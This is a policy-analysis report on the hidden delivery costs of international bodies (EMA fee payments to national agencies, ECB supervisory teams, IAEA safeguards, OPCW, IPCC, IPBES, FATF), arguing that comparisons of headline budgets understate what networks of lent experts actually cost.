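| All procedures | 87.3 | 92.1 |

The payments came within about 5 percent of the cost, although nobody had based the fees on hours, because large overpayments offset large underpayments. Evaluating a new medicine for people cost EMA and the national agencies an average of €442,400, while the average fee was €243,500. A major change to an existing authorisation cost €18,100 and brought in €72,600. Agencies that handled many such changes did well, while those that specialised in new medicines or veterinary products could lose money.

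Costs also differed between national agencies, which the averages did not show. If EMA had paid every agency the average cost of each procedure, 10 of the 29 agencies in the model would not have covered their own costs.

### Work that EMA did not pay for

National agencies received no payment for some assessments because the law set no fee for them. These included assessments of plans for testing medicines in children and of whether a medicine qualified for rare-disease incentives. EMA also paid nothing for the work of the scientist who checked the rapporteurs' evaluation of a new medicine, or for time spent in committees and working parties that was not tied to a particular procedure.

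National agencies reported another €52.5 million a year of "additional activities", such as maintaining databases, training, drafting guidelines and monitoring safety. The Commission got this figure by subtracting the calculated cost of procedures and committee time from the total the agencies said they spent on EMA work. If an agency had under-recorded its hours on procedures, the cost of the missing hours would be included in this figure.

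This is the weakest figure in the evaluation because the agencies described their activities in different ways, and the Commission could not check the figures, rule out duplication or tell how much of the work was for EMA. For example, a national database might serve both EMA and the agency's own inspectors, which would make its cost a joint one.

EMA's payments were enough to cover all the procedures and almost half of the additional activities. National agencies had to fund the rest from other sources, at more than €26 million a year plus committee time. Attributing the whole €26 million to EMA would add a cost equal to about 8 percent of its 2017 revenue. Because EMA pays for most of the national work, its headline budget is much closer to its delivery cost than the IPCC's is.

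### How the results became fees

The European Commission used the time records to design a new fee system. According to its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), the heads of the national agencies complained in September 2021 that cost-based fees would cut the agencies' income, rely on old data and recognise only some of their costs.

The European Commission kept the recorded hours but raised the cost of each hour (*Methodological aspects of the study supporting the impact assessment*, 2023). It increased labour costs by 5 percent a year from their 2016 level, or 48 percent over the eight years to 2024, and other costs by 2 percent a year. It also multiplied the agencies' hourly staff costs by 1.2 because the agencies tend to assign senior staff to EMA work.

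After consulting the agencies, the Commission raised its projection of their 2024 pay from €135.0 million to €167.7 million. Under the option it preferred, projected payments for individual procedures fell from €114.0 million to €104.2 million, while those from the annual fees that companies pay to keep a medicine on the market rose from €21.0 million to €63.5 million.

The Commission chose the extra €42 million in annual payments to keep such payments at roughly their existing share of the agencies' pay, rather than calculating it from new time records. It then checked that the amount was within the total cost the agencies had declared for work outside procedures. It acknowledged that it had accepted some costs it might have rejected if it could have measured them all. Much of the pay for procedures was based on hours worked, while much of the rest reflected a concern for stable national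 budgets.

New fee rules took effect in January 2025. They require fees based on cost and the same payment for a given type of work, whichever country does it, according to the regulation's opening provisions on Lexaris. The Commission had considered adjusting payments for national cost levels, on a scale from 51 for Bulgaria to 136 for Norway, but decided against it.

Interpol's equal values for lent officers are only accounting entries, but EMA pays national agencies money, so an agency in a low-cost country can make a surplus on work that costs a Norwegian agency more than it earns. EMA's *New fee regulation working arrangements* gives national agencies a common format for reporting performance and financial information. If they fill it in carefully, the next revision should not have to rely on data about hours worked in 2016.

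### Joint teams of bank supervisors

The European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014. Each bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and staff from national supervisors, led by someone from the ECB. Every team member is salaried, so adding up their pay would cover most of the labour by the ECB and the national supervisors.

The best-known figure covers only the ECB's expenses, which it recovers through supervisory fees. Banks paid €690 million in these fees in 2025, up from €681 million in 2024, according to Disruption Banking. National supervisors pay their own team members and recover the money through national fees or budgets.

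Suppose each of about 110 teams had eight national members who cost €120,000 a year each (the staffing and the cost are invented). The 880 national staff would cost €106 million, or 15 percent on top of the ECB's fees. A full count would also include the national inspectors who visit large banks, but not the supervision of small banks, which national supervisors carry out.

Counting staff does not ensure that national agencies supply enough of them. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *ICYMI* (2016), the EU's auditors found that the supervision system relied too heavily on national supervisors' resources and that the ECB had too little control despite its overall responsibility. Staffing was still a problem in 2023, when nine of 22 national supervisors were not providing enough staff for the joint teams and the ECB had decided not to increase its own headcount, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit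 finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023).

These vacancies would also lower any cost estimate based on the number of people actually in the teams, even though the rest of the team would have to take on the work or leave it undone when a national supervisor failed to fill a post. Someone planning a similar body should cost all the posts it needs and report separately how many are filled.

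### Time records, surveys and standard prices

EMA's evaluation took hours from time records, and salaries and overheads from a survey. The IPBES formula and Interpol's value for a lent officer are standard unit costs, which apply one price to everyone. The FATF's charge for missing assessors will probably be a standard unit cost too.

| Method | Accuracy | Burden | Scope for overstating |
|---|---|---|---|
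| Time records | Good for common, well-defined tasks, poor for rare ones | Staff log hours for months | Limited if one agency inflates its hours, large if all do |
| Surveys | Good for payroll figures, poor for loosely defined work | Days or weeks per agency | Large where nobody can check the answers |
| Standard unit costs | Reasonable on average, often wrong for one agency | Very low | Small once the price is set, but agencies can lobby over it |

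Time records were the strongest part of the EMA exercise, but they had gaps. National agencies reported very different hours for some procedures, and there were too few veterinary cases for a reliable average. The Commission could use EMA's purchase orders to check how many procedures each agency had led, but it had no such check on the hours or on how often agencies had done unpaid work.

Agencies have a reason to overstate hours that will determine their pay. Averaging limits what a single agency can gain. If 29 agencies count equally and one inflates its hours by 10 percent, the average rises by 0.3 percent. But if all 29 do the same, the calculated cost of procedures rises by 10 percent, or nearly €9 million a year on the 2016 figures.

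There is no direct evidence that agencies padded their time sheets, but in the later negotiations they chose assumptions that favoured them. In 2023, Austria pointed out in its submission to the Council of the EU that the Commission's model allowed 401 hours for a generic medicine, although the time-recording exercise had found 507. The complaint was fair and would justify a 26 percent increase in the hours, but Austria asked for only 21 percent on this ground.

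The rest of Austria's case was weaker. It calculated that the countries leading these assessments had an average cost level of 89 on the Commission's scale, but it proposed using the Dutch level of 109. It then added the two adjustments and applied them to the whole fee, including the part that pays for EMA's own staff. This raised the proposed fee from €141,200 to €198,244, with half of the new amount going to the national agency.

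National agencies also wanted a general 20 percent "sustainability factor" to cover inflation, more complex science, training and senior staff. Some of these costs are real and would not show up in time records. For example, a new assessor may spend a year shadowing colleagues before earning much in fees. But the Commission's model already included inflation and an allowance for senior staff, so a flat 20 percent risked counting some costs twice.

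According to the submission, lower payments would drive agencies away from giving scientific advice to companies developing medicines. In January 2023, no agency took on 15 of the 67 requests for advice in the first round. This is a useful sign of strain because it reflects what agencies did, not what they said they spent. However, the old payments still applied at the time, and were higher than those the agencies were asking for. The shortage of suitable scientists was probably part of the problem, and higher fees would take years to fix that.

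Surveys work better for facts that agencies already hold, such as payroll and staff numbers, than for categories that each agency defines for itself, such as the additional activities that totalled €52.5 million. A shorter list of named tasks would have given a less complete but more believable total.

Standard unit costs are the easiest to use, but someone still has to choose the price and the number of hours. A system can also accumulate many of them. EMA's old system had around 90 basic procedure fees and generated more than 18,000 invoices to companies in 2021. A single daily rate for FATF assessors would be far simpler, though it would pay too much for some and too little for others.

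Incentives are also more mixed at the FATF than at EMA. Governments earn no income from their assessors' hours, so they have less reason to overstate them. Once the charge for missing assessors is due, members that have supplied too few will want a low price, while those that have supplied more than their share may want a high one.

A sensible approach for the FATF would be to have each assessor log their hours for one full evaluation, then multiply the average time by a standard daily rate. The six to nine evaluations a year involve only 30 to 54 assessors, and five minutes of record-keeping a day takes about 1 percent of their working time. The assessed countries could do the same for their coordinating teams and estimate the rest from a short survey. Measuring the countries' time is more urgent, because estimates of their preparation costs span €42 million a year, compared with less than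 €5 million for the assessors' costs.

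## What the IAEA's own budget leaves out

The IAEA employs and pays its own inspectors, so its budget should be closer to the full cost of its work than the IPCC's is. But most of that budget pays for things other than inspections, and the inspection portion leaves out the equipment, laboratory work and staff that governments supply, as well as the cost of the records that states and nuclear plants keep for inspectors to check.

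### How much of the budget pays for safeguards

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Of this, €6.0 million is for capital projects and the rest is divided among six programmes. Nuclear verification, the programme that covers safeguards, gets €171.4 million, or 39 percent of the operating budget. The other programmes cover nuclear power, medical and farming uses of nuclear techniques, safety and security, technical cooperation, and administration. Treating the whole regular budget as the cost of a nuclear inspectorate would therefore overstate that cost by a factor of about 2.6.

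The same document gives a larger figure, €759 million, for the agency's "total resources" in 2026. This adds €129.1 million for technical cooperation, which gives member states equipment and training, and €187.6 million of work the IAEA calls "unfunded". The IAEA wants to do this work but has to find voluntary contributions for it, so about a quarter of the €759 million is a fundraising target. In 2024 the agency spent €149.9 million of extrabudgetary money, according to its annual report for that year.

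The verification budget understates the cost of verification because it excludes administration, which has its own line of €94.6 million. The agency's lawyers, accountants and recruiters serve the inspectors as well as everyone else. If we divide administration among the other five programmes in proportion to their budgets, half of it goes to verification, which then costs €218.9 million. Administration is a joint cost, so closing the safeguards department would not save all of that half, since the rest of the agency would still need a finance office.

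### Inspections, staff and days in the field

The latest year with a full set of safeguards figures is 2023, for which the IAEA published a one-page summary. The table compares 2023 with 2018. The 2018 figures come from a brochure published in 2020 (IAEA, 2020), so they are easy to mistake for 2020 figures.

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular safeguards budget (€ million) | 138.6 | 162 |
| Extrabudgetary contributions (€ million) | 18.9 | 28 |
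| Staff | 918, including contractors | 848 |
| Verifications in the field | 3,011 | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 |
| Nuclear facilities and other locations | 1,314 | 1,367 |
| Samples collected | 968 | 1,165 |

The regular budget grew by 17 percent over the five years, before adjusting for inflation, and extrabudgetary contributions grew by 48 percent. The number of verifications rose by only 4 percent and has changed little since then. The IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verifications in 2024 and, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), nearly 3,000 in 2025.

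Days in the field are a small part of the department's work. At 220 working days a year, 14,302 days is the work of 65 people, in a department of 848. The brochure lists around 275 inspectors, which would mean about 52 days in the field each. Much of the department's other work takes place at headquarters, where staff compare states' declarations with camera recordings, satellite images and laboratory results. Dividing the department's €190 million by its days in the field gives €13,300 a day, but sending an inspector on one more trip would cost far less.

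### Member State Support Programmes

Governments give the safeguards department money, equipment and expertise through Member State Support Programmes. The first began in 1977 and 24 are now active, according to the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*. One belongs to the European Commission and the others to individual countries. There were 21 in 2008.

Most of the help comes as tasks. Someone in the safeguards department writes a proposal, and a coordinating team in Vienna sends it to the support programmes. If a programme accepts, it and the IAEA each name a person to run the task. They agree on a plan, meet to review progress and write a report at the end. Governments make no annual commitment, so the IAEA cannot be sure that any programme will accept the next proposal.

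Many tasks involve developing or testing equipment. In one, a small robotic vehicle moved across the surface of a storage pool and checked the spent fuel below, a job inspectors otherwise do by hand. Governments also open their nuclear plants for training, access the IAEA could not easily replace because it has no power stations of its own. The department runs more than 90 different courses a year, in Vienna and at host facilities. The programmes also maintain and improve 16 pieces of safeguards software.

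Some governments also lend the IAEA cost-free experts, whose salaries they pay. The agency's figures include a salary among the extrabudgetary contributions if the government sends it through the agency, but may omit it if the government pays the expert directly. The IAEA promotes these placements partly as a way for governments to build their own expertise.

The IAEA cannot use voluntary contributions to pay directly for inspections. It can use them to buy equipment, software and training, and to pay for experts who are not inspectors. This rule keeps donors from financing the inspections they would most like to see, but it also means that the regular budget and voluntary contributions pay for different things. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes improvements to the agency's methods as "evermore dependent" on outside help. With only its regular budget,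 the IAEA could still send inspectors to nuclear plants, but it would struggle to replace its instruments.

The 2026 document also proposes a way to collect money, services and equipment from companies, possibly through a fund. That could make donations easier to count. The IAEA would have to be careful about who contributes, because a donor might own plants the agency inspects or sell equipment the agency uses.

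The European Commission's programme gives an idea of how much one large donor contributes. According to *The European Commission Cooperative Support Programme* (Gonçalves, Abousahl and colleagues, 2014), it took part in 132 tasks between 1981 and 2014 and listed 47 in summer 2014. The IAEA had recently approved six of the Commission's inventions for use in safeguards, including an ultrasonic seal that leaves a trace if someone opens a container. Plants in several countries had installed about 900 of these seals. The Commission's laboratories also built a system that lets IAEA staff follow more than 150 nuclear websites they had previously checked one by one.

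About 30 percent of the Commission's tasks were joint or closely coordinated with other support programmes. Adding up what each programme reports could therefore count some tasks twice.

### What the support is worth

The best figure for the cash is the €28 million in extrabudgetary contributions to safeguards in 2023. In 2008 the IAEA put contributions through the support programmes at more than 12.5 million a year, though its article omits the currency symbol. Whether that figure was in euros or dollars, the amount has at least doubled, before adjusting for inflation.

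The need for funding beyond the regular budget has also grown. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* lists €69.1 million of safeguards work that the regular budget did not cover over those two years, up from €45.7 million in 2018–2019. The €28 million received in 2023 would have paid for about four-fifths of the 2022–2023 annual average of €34.6 million.

The same document also describes resources that "cannot be easily tallied", including equipment and software from national research programmes, access to nuclear facilities, and outside experts' time. The IPCC similarly describes its administrative support as "not quantifiable". But national laboratories know who works on which project, so they could at least give the IAEA a list of the people involved and the months each worked.

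American spending shows why the total is hard to find. In the years before 2025, Congress usually provided about $90 million a year in voluntary contributions for the whole agency. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) records €23.7 million from the United States for the main technical cooperation fund and €15.4 million for particular projects, or about $42 million in all. If 2024 was a typical year, that leaves a little under $50 million for nuclear safety, security and safeguards combined.

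That remainder is a rough upper limit on what the voluntary contribution provides for safeguards, and the true amount is probably well below it. It excludes other American help, such as the safeguards research that the US Department of Energy funds at its national laboratories from its own budget. The IAEA receives some of the resulting instruments, but the research also serves American purposes, so only part of its cost should be counted as a cost of the IAEA's work.

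The table gives a rough value for help that does not pass through the IAEA's accounts. The number of environmental samples and the total number of courses come from IAEA figures. Everything else is an assumption, including that half the courses take place at host facilities and that a year of expert labour is priced at €150,000.

| Help in kind, per year | Assumption | € million |
|---|---|---|
| Research and equipment tasks | 200–300 tasks, a quarter to half of one person's year each | 7.5–22.5 |
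| Cost-free experts paid directly by governments | 10–30 people | 1.5–4.5 |
| Analysis of environmental samples | 600 samples at €3,000–10,000 | 1.8–6.0 |
| Training at host facilities | 45 courses at €20,000–60,000 | 0.9–2.7 |
| Total | | 11.7–35.7 |

The number of tasks matters most. The Commission alone listed 47 in 2014, but many programmes are much smaller. The table may also count some work the IAEA pays for, since a laboratory may charge for its analysis. Even so, in-kind help is probably comparable to the €28 million in cash, so counting only the cash could miss half of what governments give.

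### Whether contributions make inspections more efficient

An analyst tested the effect of these contributions with a regression on the IAEA's published figures from 1980 to 2022. A regression estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other factors constant. The main outcome was person-days of inspection. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a nuclear facility for up to eight hours. If better instruments and training save inspectors time, person-days should fall as voluntary spending rises.

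The model accounted for the amount of nuclear material under safeguards, the number of facilities, and how many of them enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It also included the number of states that had given inspectors wider access, the number of remote monitoring streams, and the year.

Extrabudgetary spending had no measurable effect, with a coefficient that was close to zero and not statistically significant. There was also no useful effect in a second test, which used the number of inspections. The clearest saving came from integrated safeguards, a lighter set of checks for states where the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Each additional state under this arrangement was associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year.

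The test is too weak to show that the money is wasted. Voluntary money goes largely to laboratories, software and other work that does not appear in person-days. A new instrument can take years to reach inspectors, but the model compares spending and inspections in the same year. Better equipment might also help inspectors find more in the same number of days, which the model would record as no improvement.

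The remote monitoring result is another reason for caution. In the model, remote monitoring was associated with more inspection days, although the IAEA estimated that it saved about 277 person-days in 2010. The study had only 43 years of data, and many of its variables rose together over that time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The finding does not change the delivery cost, because a contribution costs the donor the same whether or not it saves an inspector's time.

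### Who else does the checking

States under comprehensive safeguards must keep a national system of accounting for nuclear material. Plant operators measure what comes in, what goes out and what remains, and a national authority reports the results to the IAEA. These reports and other declarations provide the "great majority" of the information the agency uses, according to its 2020 brochure. IAEA inspectors then check a selection of the records against the material.

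This accounting is better treated as a compliance cost than as a delivery cost. The IAEA could not reach its conclusions without it, but the states and plants being checked do the work under their own obligations, much as a country prepares evidence for a FATF evaluation. The work of outside laboratories is a delivery cost, because they analyse samples that IAEA inspectors have collected and so help the agency do its own job.

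| Work | Who does it | Type of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, training and lent experts | Governments and their laboratories | Delivery |
| Analysis of IAEA samples | Outside laboratories | Delivery |
| Joint inspections | Regional inspectors and the IAEA | Delivery, shared with the regional body |
| National and regional accounting | Governments and regional bodies | Compliance |
| Measurements, records and escorts for inspectors | Plant operators | Compliance |

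Regional inspectorates are the hardest case. The 1957 Euratom treaty made the European Commission responsible for checking nuclear material in what is now the European Union. The Commission keeps accounts of this material for the whole region and employs its own inspectors, who sometimes inspect plants jointly with the IAEA. Gonçalves and colleagues describe a portable instrument that measures uranium on site. The two bodies used it in joint inspections of European fuel factories, and the IAEA later began using it outside Europe.

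The EU would need most of these inspectors even without the IAEA, because its own treaty requires the checks. Little of their pay therefore counts as an IAEA cost under the additional-cost test. But the IAEA would have to do more work in Europe if the Commission closed its inspectorate. Someone planning a new inspectorate also could not assume that a regional body would help.

Equipment raises the same problem. One of the Commission's laboratories bought a large instrument for measuring uranium particles, partly with money from Euratom's safeguards service. The instrument analyses samples for both Euratom and the IAEA, so its cost could reasonably be split by the number of samples from each.

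Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material. Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones. ABACC borrows most of these inspectors from institutions in their own countries for particular missions, so a full count of its cost would include the inspectors' time as well as its own budget.

Operators probably bear the largest unbilled cost. The next table gives estimates of their compliance costs, valuing one person's work for a year at €100,000. The numbers of locations and days in the field are IAEA figures for 2023, but the staffing levels are assumptions.

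| Compliance work, per year | Assumption | € million |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements and records | 1,367 locations, half a person to two people each | 68–273 |
| Escorts for inspectors | One to three plant staff for each of 14,302 days | 7–20 |
| National authorities | 90 states, 3–10 people each | 27–90 |
| Total | | 102–383 |

The last row excludes 100 states that have little or no nuclear material and report much less under special protocols. Plants vary even more widely around their average. A hospital with some depleted uranium for shielding may need a few hours of paperwork a year, while a factory that handles uranium powder has to measure material constantly and stop work to take an inventory.

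Operators would do much of this work without the IAEA. Nuclear fuel is expensive and dangerous, so they need to know where it is, and safety regulators would ask anyway. The additional cost comes from the extra precision, reporting and access that safeguards require. Measuring that cost would take a survey of a few dozen plants.

### €315,823 in kind

The IAEA does publish a value for in-kind support to technical cooperation. In 2024 it recorded €315,823 from 58 member states, about 0.2 percent of total resources of €135.4 million. The programme had 810 active projects.

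The figure covers only experts (€253,593) and training courses (€62,231). At the €790 a day used earlier for FATF assessors, the expert total would buy 321 days, or about a year and a half of one person's work. Germany's in-kind contributions totalled €1,000 and Norway's €600. The United States gave €39 million in cash and had €10,705 recorded in kind.

The amounts also look like standard rates, with Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Iraq and Samoa each at exactly €1,000. The yearly totals fell from €271,000 in 2019 to €61,000 in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most travel, and recovered to €262,000 in 2022. The IAEA most likely records fees and meeting costs that it would otherwise have paid, for example when an expert travels to a project without charging for the work.

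A record of that kind would miss most of what governments put into these projects. When the IAEA supplies a radiotherapy machine, for example, the hospital has to provide a suitable room, electricity and trained staff for years. Some of that is part of running a hospital and should not be counted in the IAEA's cost, but time spent planning the project or training people from other countries should be. The €315,823 is therefore a poor guide to the total. It also concerns technical cooperation, so it should not be included in an estimate for safeguards.

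### Ships for Syria's chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check that states have destroyed their chemical weapons, received much more in-kind help in 2013 and 2014. After Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, the OPCW and the United Nations oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from the country during its civil war.

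Governments gave around €50 million to an OPCW trust fund for the work. Outside the fund, Denmark and Norway supplied cargo ships, several navies escorted them, and Italy provided a port. The United States also fitted out a ship, the *Cape Ray*, to neutralise about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea. At an invented rate of €30,000 a day for a cargo ship and its crew, two ships would cost about €11 million over six months, not counting the warships or the *Cape Ray*.

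Most of this was a compliance cost, even though Syria did not pay it. The treaty requires each state to pay for destroying its own weapons, but Syria said it could not afford to, so other governments paid. The OPCW's delivery cost covered checking the stocks and confirming their destruction. Including the cost of the ships would make inspection look far more expensive than it was. A planner should still remember that an inspectorate may find weapons whose owner cannot pay to remove them.

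### A corrected range for safeguards

The figures above give a range for the delivery cost of IAEA safeguards in 2023. Applying the 2026 ratio to the 2023 budget gives €45 million for the safeguards share of administration. The low estimate uses half of that, because the agency would need some of the same staff anyway. For regional inspectors, the table uses an invented figure of €40 million a year for what Euratom and ABACC together spend on inspections and samples, and assigns between none and half of it to the IAEA.

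| Delivery cost, 2023 (€ million) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Regular safeguards budget | 162 | 162 |
| Extrabudgetary contributions | 28 | 28 |
| Share of the agency's administration | 22 | 45 |
| Help in kind from governments | 12 | 36 |
| Share of regional inspectors' work | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 224 | 291 |

On these assumptions, safeguards cost between 38 and 80 percent more than their regular budget. Much of the difference is money the IAEA already reports under other headings. Help that nobody bills to the agency, including the regional inspectors, is worth between €12 million and €56 million.

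The high estimate would rise to about €313 million if each research task took one person a full year instead of half a year. The regular budget for verification has also grown to €171.4 million in 2026, which adds €11–12 million to both ends of the range once administration is included.

Compliance would add another €102–383 million, which matters to a government thinking of putting a new industry under similar inspections.

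## Whether comparing the two kinds of budget misleads

A government choosing between a panel of borrowed experts and a team of paid inspectors would probably start with what existing bodies publish. The IPCC spent about $8 million from its trust fund in 2025, while the IAEA's regular budget for safeguards was €162 million in 2023. On those figures the panel looks like a bargain. The argument that such comparisons mislead runs as follows:

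1. Network bodies' headline budgets leave out a large share of the resources they use.
2. Inspectorates' headline budgets include most of theirs.
3. People compare the two to work out what a function costs.
4. The comparison therefore makes networks look cheaper than they are.

### Four budgets and four delivery costs

| Body and year | Headline budget (million) | Estimated delivery cost (million) | Ratio | Quality of the evidence |
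|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2025 | $8 | $18–22 | 2.3–2.8 | Weak: nobody has counted authors' hours, and one Japanese-funded office sets the price of all support units |
| IPBES, 2022 | $6.6 | $13.4–17.4 | 2.0–2.6 | Fair: a published list of in-kind support, but assumed hours and an old salary figure |
| FATF, 2024 | €14.3 | €16–23 | 1.1–1.6 | Weak: team sizes come from the FATF's procedures, most of the days are assumptions |
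| IAEA safeguards, 2023 | €162 | €224–291 | 1.4–1.8 | Mixed: good for cash, rough for help in kind and regional inspectors |

The IPCC's delivery cost includes the estimated unbilled labour and $0.9 million of in-kind help recorded in its 2024 accounts. The FATF's delivery cost includes lent assessors, reviewers and delegates, the experts who check follow-up reports and, in the high estimate, the salaries of eight secondees.

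The first premise holds for the IPCC and IPBES, whose headline figures leave out between half and two-thirds of the resources they use. The IPCC estimate is probably low, because it excludes travel paid for by governments or employers. According to the IPCC's *Progress Report by the Secretariat* (2025), the panel's February 2025 session in Hangzhou had 420 participants, and the trust fund supported 104 of them, including secretariat staff and translators. If the other 316 each spent $3,750 on the trip, the rate IPBES budgets for an author meeting, the session cost their governments and employers nearly $1.2 million.

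The FATF fits the premise poorly because its budget pays for a fairly large secretariat and therefore leaves out only 12 to 37 percent of the delivery cost. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the estimate assumes that 40 delegations read each evaluation. In 2024–25, 146 jurisdictions attended FATF plenaries in person, according to *About the FATF*, a summary of the annual report by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. If the other 106 spent a day or two on every evaluation, they would add €0.5–1.5 million a year to the delivery cost.

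The second premise depends on which IAEA figure is treated as the headline. The regular safeguards budget leaves out 28 to 44 percent of the delivery cost, which may be more than the FATF's budget leaves out. But much of that gap is extrabudgetary money and a share of administration, which the IAEA publishes under other headings. Once these are added, only 5 to 19 percent of the delivery cost remains outside the agency's accounts.

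That remainder still matters to the work. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 26 outside laboratories that are qualified to analyse samples. They are in 13 countries and at the European Commission. Safeguards staff had 78 training courses in the year to June 2025. The IAEA held 34 of them outside Vienna, mainly at governments' nuclear plants.

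The IAEA's budget also leaves out the future cost of former employees' health insurance, which no government covers in kind. The agency pays the bills as they arrive and sets nothing aside. By the end of 2023 it owed €409 million for this insurance, nearly a full year's regular budget, according to its 2026–2027 programme. Part of its inspectors' compensation for this year's work will therefore appear in budgets decades from now. The IPCC's audited accounts, by contrast, already include increases in what it owes for the same benefit.

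The share of its labour that a body pays for is a better guide to how much its budget omits than whether it is a network or an inspectorate. The IPCC pays for very little of the labour behind its reports, while the FATF and the IAEA pay for most of theirs.

### Who makes the comparison

The third premise has the least evidence behind it. It is easy to find headline figures treated as full costs or compared with unlike things. Down To Earth gave $1.5 million as the "total cost" of an IPBES report, and IDDRI, a French policy institute, compared IPBES's published budget with the cost of a G7 or G20 summit. Much of a summit's bill is for leaders' security and the host city's preparations, while IPBES's budget does not cover the work of the people who write its reports.

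Direct comparisons that present a network as a cheaper way to do a job than an inspectorate are harder to find. The debate over how to govern AI is an obvious place to look, because UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman have both called for a body like the IAEA. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argued for a loose network of institutions instead of a central body, mainly because a network can adapt quickly and survive the failure of one part, whereas bureaucracy and rivalry between states could slow a central body down. Those arguments don't depend on a network being cheap.

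The comparison could easily mislead planners, but there is little evidence of how many it has misled. The mistake would matter most when a planner uses a published budget as the starting point for estimating a new body's costs.

### What happens to the gap

IAEA safeguards are by far the most expensive of the four bodies, whether measured by headline budget or delivery cost. The order of the other three becomes uncertain when measured by delivery cost, because the IPCC's headline budget is about half the FATF's but their delivery costs are roughly the same.

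The gap between the IPCC and the IAEA narrows when measured by delivery cost. The IPCC's trust fund spent about €7.4 million in 2025, and the IAEA's safeguards budget was about 22 times as large, but safeguards cost between 11 and 17 times as much to deliver. For IPBES, the ratio falls from about 26 to between 13 and 23. The argument is therefore right that the headline figures make these two panels look cheaper relative to the IAEA than they are.

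The conclusion may be wrong for the FATF. The IAEA's safeguards budget is 11 times the FATF's, and safeguards cost between 10 and 18 times as much to deliver as the FATF's work. Better accounting could therefore make the FATF look cheaper compared with IAEA safeguards, because the safeguards budget leaves out so much of the support that safeguards work receives.

The answer also depends on whether one looks at the ratio or the difference. The safeguards budget exceeds the IPCC's spending by about €155 million, but the gap between their delivery costs is more than €200 million. The gap widens because the IAEA's omissions, though a smaller share of its much larger total, are greater in money. The safeguards budget leaves out at least €62 million, more than the IPCC, IPBES and the FATF together are likely to cost. For a finance ministry that cares about total spending, full accounting strengthens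 the case that a panel is the smaller commitment.

The choice of IAEA budget affects the comparison more than unbilled work does. Someone who looks up "the IAEA's budget" will find €442 million for 2026, which is 60 times the IPCC's spending. Using the safeguards budget instead lowers the ratio to 22, a bigger correction than adding all the unbilled work at both bodies.

A higher price for scientists' time would not close the gap. If the IPCC's authors cost as much as UN programme officers, its delivery cost would be $27–39 million, and safeguards would still cost at least six times as much.

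### The case for headline budgets

Governments have to agree on the headline budget, and they argue hard over small changes to it. The IAEA's secretariat proposed a budget for 2026 and 2027 that rose with expected inflation, at 3.8 percent a year. Member states refused the adjustment, which removed €51.0 million over the two years. By contrast, each government decides for itself what its own laboratories spend on safeguards research, and it can change that amount without the others' agreement.

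IPBES members have struggled to agree even on a budget of under $10 million. IDDRI described a session around 2017 at which donor countries cited austerity and some countries that gave nothing argued that only developed countries should pay. The members eventually adopted what IDDRI called a "survival" budget for the next year. IPBES might not exist if it had needed to collect another $4–8 million in cash to pay its experts.

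A defender of headline budgets could also argue that a network's small budget reflects a real advantage, because governments and universities can contribute large amounts of labour without first agreeing how to share the cost. A body that needs €7 million in common funds is easier to set up than one that needs €20 million, even if both use the same total resources.

The headline budget also covers what the body can control. In its March 2026 fundraising paper, the IPCC listed ways to save money, such as freezing a vacant junior post or halving the CHF 50,000 it offers the leaders of its working groups for support. Both would reduce spending from the trust fund. The secretariat does not control the authors' time in this way, so it would be odd to hold it responsible for a total that includes those hours.

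Auditors can also check a published budget, so it can mislead only by what it leaves out. They can trace the IPCC's 2024 spending to invoices and payrolls, but they can't do the same for its authors' time. A body could therefore choose a low daily rate for that time to look frugal, or a high one to get credit for its members' generosity.

These arguments justify using the headline budget to show how much money members must jointly provide next year, but not to measure what the work costs. The political advantage also depends on institutions being willing to contribute the labour.

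### The case for delivery cost

Supplying an assessor to the FATF takes a much larger share of staff time from a small ministry than from a large one. An assessor spends roughly 60 to 120 days on one evaluation. For a ministry with 60 specialists in financial crime, that is less than 1 percent of their combined working time for the year. For a ministry with three, it is between 9 and 18 percent, and the other two have to cover the cases. The FATF's budget shows no cost for either ministry's assessor.

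A group of such countries that wanted to set up its own assessment body would have to hire or train people. It would learn little from the budget of a network whose members can easily lend experts. The network's delivery cost, with labour priced at replacement cost, is much closer to what the group would need.

Delivery cost also shows what a body could lose if its donors leave. A network can save cash for a bad year. The IPCC began 2026 with CHF 14.7 million in its trust fund, about twice what it spent in 2025, and IPBES's rules require a reserve of 10 percent of its average annual budget. The IPCC's fund has shrunk by roughly 30 percent in recent years, Inside Climate News reports, but its chair, Jim Skea, said there should be enough to finish the reports planned up to 2029.

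No network can store labour in the same way. If universities stopped releasing their staff, the IPCC would have no reserve of authors' hours. Paying the authors at the cost of UN programme officers would use up its whole trust fund of about $17 million in nine to 17 months.

A headline budget can be a poor guide to the work an international body does. The IPCC's harshest plan for a funding crisis would cut its spending in 2027 by 68 percent, but if the authors and support units carried on as before, the delivery cost would fall by only about a third. A comparison of headline budgets that year would make the panel look about three times as cheap as before.

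An existing inspectorate's annual budget can also mislead a planner, because the inspectorate already owns its equipment. In June 2025 the IAEA's safeguards department had about 55,600 items in use, which had cost more than €259 million, and it had installed equipment in 59 countries. The IAEA valued the department's assets, including buildings and other infrastructure, at €313 million. A new inspectorate of similar size would have to find much of that sum in its first years or ask governments to donate the equipment. The IAEA expects to need more money for replacements from the late 2020s than it has received in the past.

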